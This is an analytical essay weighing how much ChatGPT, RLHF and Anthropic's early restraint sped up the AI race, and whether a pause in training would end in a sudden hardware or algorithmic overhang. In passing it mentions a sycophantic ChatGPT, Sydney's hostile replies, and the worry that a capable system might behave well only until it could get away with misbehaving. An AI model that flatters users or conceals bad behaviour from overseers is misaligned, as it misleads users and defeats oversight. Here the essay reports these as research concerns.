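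Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of this effect because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also denied that the result would have happened anyway, because much time had passed since GPT-3 (he said a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years) and the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

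Christiano replied that ChatGPT had made such an impression because people had not noticed how good language models already were. He said they would have noticed anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release". He thought it more sensible to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also suspected that if Habryka gave such a large effect to every comparable event, such as the invention of the transformer or Google's decisions about scaling, the total would far exceed the real variation in AI investment.

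So Christiano asked for a total. Habryka estimated all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google spent internally. He thought this varied by about 50 percent from year to year, and that about half the variation depended on which products took off. That half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of it.

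Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was "probably happy to agree" to an increase of $10 billion, which is 2 percent of $500 billion or 5 percent of $200 billion. He also withdrew part of his objection about how effects add up. For independent causes, it is the variances that add rather than the effect sizes, so a hundred such causes could each shift investment by $10 billion if its standard deviation is $100 billion.

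Christiano then guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show a calculation, but a simple one gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2 percent increase puts it about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a 5 percent increase about three and a half weeks ahead. The speedup is smaller if extra money brings diminishing returns or if skilled people are scarcer than money. He guessed that the release as a whole, including effects other than money, brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

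Habryka's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go toward AGI much more directly than most AI investment, so he counted each dollar as three to five. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and he expected the new investment to attract more.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the extra weight Habryka gives to money aimed at AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Habryka admitted "huge uncertainty" about the weight, which came from an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to hasten AGI as a dollar spent on AGI research. The direction seems right, since a dollar that trains a larger model should do more for AGI than a dollar spent on self-driving cars. But the largest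 known sum of this kind was Microsoft's $10 billion, which Microsoft was already negotiating before ChatGPT's release. And if GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement in March, much of the other money was not extra but came a few months early. Both points favour an estimate closer to Christiano's.

Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January. That number may be too high. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that the UBS estimate relied on traffic estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb, and he trusted the New York Times's figure of 30 million users after two months more. The court filings support Willison. UBS had reported about 13 million visitors a day, but Altman privately told Nadella in late January that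 ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, according to GeekWire. However, OpenAI couldn't serve any more users than that and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, so demand was as extraordinary as Habryka thought.

Some of Habryka's worries can't be expressed as a number of weeks. He expected regulation to become much harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI, and he considered them less careful than the existing laboratories. Another commenter replied that very large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public more willing to regulate. If ChatGPT led policymakers to pay attention to AI sooner, delaying its release would also have delayed their response.

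### Was it worth developing RLHF early?

Christiano's case for RLHF does not depend on ChatGPT. He writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He expected serious problems, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good, and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But he thought researchers would learn more about these failures by building the simple version and studying it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

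RLHF has since produced at least one good example of what he had in mind, a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that users complained. Chen explained on the podcast that OpenAI trains its models to give answers that earn more approval from users, such as a thumbs up, and that the models start to flatter people if OpenAI gets the balance wrong.

On the commercial side, Christiano claimed that OpenAI could have got nearly the same result from imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. He compared two OpenAI models. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, using full reinforcement learning, with a second model that predicts human ratings. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested 003 was a real but modest improvement. A commenter who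 used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002. Another commenter had got poor results from 002 in small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, which would weaken the comparison. 002 had also already learned from human ratings, so the comparison tests the reinforcement learning more than the human feedback. It still counts against Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only substantial change since GPT-3, because both models were built on GPT-3.5, a stronger base model than GPT-3.

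In February 2023 Habryka thought he had better evidence. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot, known as Sydney, quickly became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had given Microsoft a product it could not sell. One commenter agreed with Branwen that Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of them used RLHF. A guess in the thread, which its writer called "pretty uninformed", partly supports Habryka. It was that RLHF may add only a little to good answers but help rather more in avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by whether they can prevent bad answers.

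This seems the most likely reading of the evidence, though Sydney is a single case, and using it as evidence means guessing how Microsoft trained it. If this reading is right, RLHF mattered most to large companies with reputations to protect, such as Google. A start-up could have released something cruder.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference to safety if other people would have developed it anyway, and had done harm by speeding up AI if they would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He had never thought that RLHF would go undiscovered. He wanted researchers to have it before it became commercially important, so that they could start on the next problem.

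The reply works if having RLHF a few years earlier helped safety research more than business. Suppose that without Christiano's team, RLHF for language models had arrived in 2021 instead of 2019. A popular chatbot also needed the stronger models of 2022, so ChatGPT could still have come out on time, but safety researchers would have had two years less experience with RLHF. In that case, the early work helped safety research and had almost no commercial effect. If RLHF had arrived in 2024, ChatGPT might have come out later or been a worse product, and Habryka's complaint would be stronger.

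But safety research may also have to wait for better models. Christiano admits that the follow-up work, including debate, did not go well with models as large as GPT-3. He had expected it to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. So the two early years probably helped safety less than he had hoped, and they probably did little to speed up the race either. He guesses that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

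### What Anthropic's restraint delayed

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but decided not to release it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company had worried about starting an arms race, according to NDTV. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT. "Probably the world gained a few months", Amodei said, and he thought Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

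Holding Claude back could have delayed a race by about a few months at most, because Anthropic controlled only its own release and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. Even that assumes Claude would have attracted similar public attention. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3.5 models for months, mostly to developers, without attracting such attention, and Anthropic was a young company that few people had heard of. Claude would probably have had to be free and easy to use, as ChatGPT was. But Anthropic could not have known how the public would react, so holding Claude back may have been a sensible precaution even if it delayed nothing.

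Claude was also not a secret, even though Anthropic kept it private. The New York Times reported that some OpenAI executives wanted to release a chatbot quickly because they feared that rivals would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI updated a chatbot it had already built and launched it thirteen days later. One commenter on Anthropic's published views thought that people at OpenAI had learned what Claude could do, and gave a 30 percent chance that this was a large part of why OpenAI developed ChatGPT. According to Kahn, OpenAI started on its chatbot in early 2022, which makes that less likely, but fear of Claude could still have affected the release date.

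Brockman, Chen and Turley attribute the launch to failed alternatives, a wish for quick feedback from users and the approaching holidays, rather than to rivals. OpenAI told Kahn that the launch came during its fundraising by coincidence. None of this contradicts the newspaper's anonymous sources. The executives could have wanted both to get feedback and to be first, and the people who ran the launch have reason to emphasise the more attractive motive.

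In mid-2023 another commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by 3 to 5 months, mainly because OpenAI had probably released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival. He regarded this as a lower bound, since earlier products bring in money and talent that speed up later ones. The person he was debating thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. They argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for longer, its researchers would have kept working on GPT-4, and that the leading companies already had enough money to go at nearly full speed.

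That reply is persuasive. Christiano thought that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have caused a delay of 1 to 4 weeks, so bringing it forward could hardly have sped things up by 3 to 5 months. Even on Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, Anthropic would have to account for most or all of ChatGPT's effect. The guess also leaves out what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. They came from OpenAI, and if they had stayed, they might have made it more cautious or helped it release GPT-4 sooner.

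## Would a pause in AI training be followed by a sudden jump?

Since 2023, some people worried about advanced AI have called for a pause in training more powerful models. Opponents often answer that the pause would end in a sudden jump. They argue that chipmakers would keep improving their chips while developers were barred from large training runs. This would create a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that developers could quickly use but have not yet used. When the pause ended, developers would use it all at once, and AI would improve in a few months by as much as it would otherwise have improved in years.

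This what-if is about the future, so the minimal-rewrite rule applies to current trends rather than to a historical record. An analyst may assume a trend will continue unchanged through the pause only if it doesn't depend on something the pause takes away.

### Two versions of the argument

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose used the overhang as part of a wider case against a pause. She expected a real pause to cover training but not chip research, because chips have too many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. She argued that lifting the ban gradually would only partly help, because the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a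 pause.

Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. If progress is gradual, each model is only modestly stronger than the last, and researchers can use well-tested models to help align the next one. After a jump, they would have much less time to notice a problem and fix it.

An older version of the argument is that AI developers should advance quickly so that no backlog builds up. If the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computing power to run, no breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society has time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman gave this as a reason for OpenAI to hurry, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Altman then rushed to build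 far more computing hardware, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as proof that the reason was an excuse.

Their other objections are to the argument itself. Intelligence may have thresholds, so an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand such AIs run instead. Also, if training a model takes more hardware than running it, the training hardware can run many copies once the model is finished. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but only about 8 to run. On those figures, the training hardware could run 1,250 copies, so advancing quickly doesn't prevent a backlog.

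### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose training stops for two years while everything else continues as before, with chips improving 1.4 times a year. That figure is illustrative, slightly above the 1.3 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 6 times a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

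Gains from chips and algorithms multiply, as Hernandez and Brown observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), and their product is the growth in effective computing power. After two years, chips alone give 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2 times as much, and algorithms alone give 6 × 6, or 36 times. Both together give about 70 times. With an older estimate of 3 times a year for algorithms, the total is about 18 times.

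Developers who never paused would also have had about 8 times today's effective computing power after one year and 70 times after two, and they would have trained new models along the way. So the overhang argument is about how fast AI changes after a pause. It doesn't show that AI would end up further ahead than if nobody had paused.

The change could still be very fast. If developers catch up completely within six months of the pause ending, they make two and a half years of progress in that time, a gain of about 200-fold. If they simply resume at the old rate, the gain over the same six months is about 3-fold.

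Some people have suggested much larger jumps. One commenter calculated that a three-year pause would allow training runs 32,000 times larger, by multiplying factors of 64 for better chips, 64 for better algorithms and 8 for higher spending. For chips, the commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards in three years, each four times better than the last. Nvidia has actually taken about two years per generation, and if chips improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, they would be only 2.2 times better after three years. For spending, the commenter assumed that companies would keep doubling their training budgets during the pause, even though the law would forbid the training runs.

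### Would chips keep improving?

The overhang argument has a problem with cotenability, which is whether its assumptions can hold together. It assumes that chips would improve at the same pace during a pause, even though the pause would remove some of the demand that pays for that improvement. David Manheim's story of a late start and a fast finish needed extra chipmaking licences for a similar reason.

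An essay drafted in August 2023 makes this objection at length. It predicts that if governments banned large training runs, companies would spend less on chip research, factories, data centres and AI research, and fewer people would enter the field. A shortfall in any of these can slow progress. Many of the steps also have to happen in order, so catching up after a pause could take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without one.

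Several commenters replied that demand for chips would hold up, because Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games and companies would still need chips to run existing models. Commenters also argued that chipmakers' existing commitments would delay any cut in research by a few years. One thought that expertise and the supply chain limit chip progress more than demand does. The essay's author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that bottlenecks would prevent a sharp jump, but a commenter answered that factories may have been unable to expand any faster.

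The reply is convincing for a pause of a year or two, but much less so for the ten or twenty years in Belrose's example. Over two years, slower chip progress would also make only a small difference. If lower demand cut chip progress from 1.4 times a year to 1.2, chips would improve about 1.4 times over the pause instead of about 2. Lower demand might have a bigger effect on the number of chips, since companies could cancel data centres sooner than chipmakers could abandon a new design.

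### Overhangs in other technologies

The researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all. He searched for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. A case counted as an overhang only if the pause also had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs drove the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

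Heninger found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 because of the Second World War. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables showed almost exactly the right pattern, but their pause was technical, since the next generation needed three simultaneous changes to work. After Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, Americans drank less than before it. Production costs would have been a better test, but Heninger could not find comparable figures.

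The land speed record is a useful comparison because record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. A pause in building these cars could not slow engine development, so the counterfactual passes the cotenability test. It is less clear that the AI version passes, because AI developers are among the main customers for the chips they use, and a pause in training could slow chip development.

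Heninger suggests other reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people.

One reader objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which will get cheaper anyway. This is a fair reason to give the survey little weight, but it makes the argument depend on how much of AI's progress comes from computing power.

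### Algorithms as the larger backlog

The evidence on that question has moved towards algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

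The size of the jump therefore depends on how a pause affects algorithmic progress. The table applies the worked example to four kinds of two-year pause, assuming that anything the pause does not affect continues at its present rate.

| What the pause stops | Gain during the pause | Further gain available when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs larger than today's largest | 36 times, from algorithms | 2 times, from chips |
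| Training of any more capable model, but not research | None | 70 times, from both |
| All AI research and training | None | 2 times, from chips |
| Production of more or better chips | 36 times, from algorithms | None at first, because factories take years to build |

A fixed limit on the size of training runs leaves a small overhang because it is hardly a pause. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today will need fewer than 10²⁵ in about fifteen months. A ban on all AI research also leaves a small overhang, and it does stop progress, but it is the hardest to enforce. A jump is most worrying in the second row, where research continues but nobody may train a better model.

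Even there, 70 is probably too high, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in computing power, so a slowdown in that investment also slows algorithmic progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements also help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a new model design raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discard such an idea or never find out how well it works in large ones.

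An experiment by Patel and Han (2026) is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or a little under 2 times a year. They measured only the first stage of training and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so their result is not directly comparable with the 6 times a year for AI as a whole. But it suggests that a ban on large runs would leave a smaller backlog of proven algorithms than the worked example assumes. Better data would probably keep accumulating, since people can collect and filter it without training a large model.

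### How a pause ends

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a pause leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can catch up with where they would have been.

A pause could plausibly end suddenly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after seeing a rival country pull ahead. Stein-Perlman suggests planning for what follows, for example by raising the limit gradually or requiring safety tests for each large run.

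He expects progress after a pause to fall somewhere between full recovery and a simple return to the old rate. A similar question is how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. Successful models also bring in revenue, investment, researchers and data, and a pause would interrupt all of these. AI Impacts therefore considers full recovery even less realistic than it first appears.

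Some proposals from 2026 would slow AI without letting a large backlog build up. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support efforts to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with several options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest, which they see as a stopgap, is a temporary pause during which companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers. The pause could give way to minimum shares of computing power, perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which the government would adjust as it measured how capable models were becoming. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

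Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving computing power away from research that makes models more capable and towards serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With labour unchanged, the cut would slow progress to (19/64)^0.45, or about 58 percent, of its old speed. Algorithms would then improve about 8-fold in two years instead of 36-fold. The real slowdown could be larger, because AI now does some of the labour and needs chips to do it.

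This reduces the backlog of algorithms, but the company could still move its chips back to research quickly if the limit ended. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think the world should use that year to prepare a more lasting policy.

A restriction may be easier to get around than its designers expected. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and making all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that publishing algorithms is safe only if inspectors monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. Anthropic's figures suggest that much smaller clusters than expected may be enough. Another LessWrong user replied that these figures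 described most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and that its strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### How much time a pause would buy

The value of a pause depends on when AI would otherwise have become dangerous. In the worked example, suppose AI becomes dangerous at either 20 or 200 times today's effective computing power. The table shows how many months from now it would take developers to reach each level, assuming a two-year pause that stops progress completely.

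| Dangerous level | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up in six months | Pause, then the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 17 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 200 times | 30 months | 30 months | 54 months |

If the danger is near, the pause gains ten months even in the worst case for its supporters. If the danger is further off and developers catch up completely, the pause gains nothing and shortens the time they spend between the two levels from 13 months to less than 3. That could be a serious loss if, as Stein-Perlman thinks, time is most valuable for safety when models are close to dangerous. The 2023 essay questions whether developers could use up a backlog so quickly, and the evidence on bottlenecks supports that doubt. The likely result lies between the last two columns, so a two-year pause should usually gain some time, but less than two years.

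Belrose argued that safety researchers would make little progress during a pause, as had happened before GPT-3, if they could study only existing models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This weakens Belrose's objection, at least for a short pause.

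Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He prefers legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

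If America paused, China would be the substitute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). That assumes Chinese progress would continue at the same rate without new American models. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new algorithms to steal. America could therefore pause for somewhat longer than its present lead before China overtook it, though probably not for the many years that Lifland wants.
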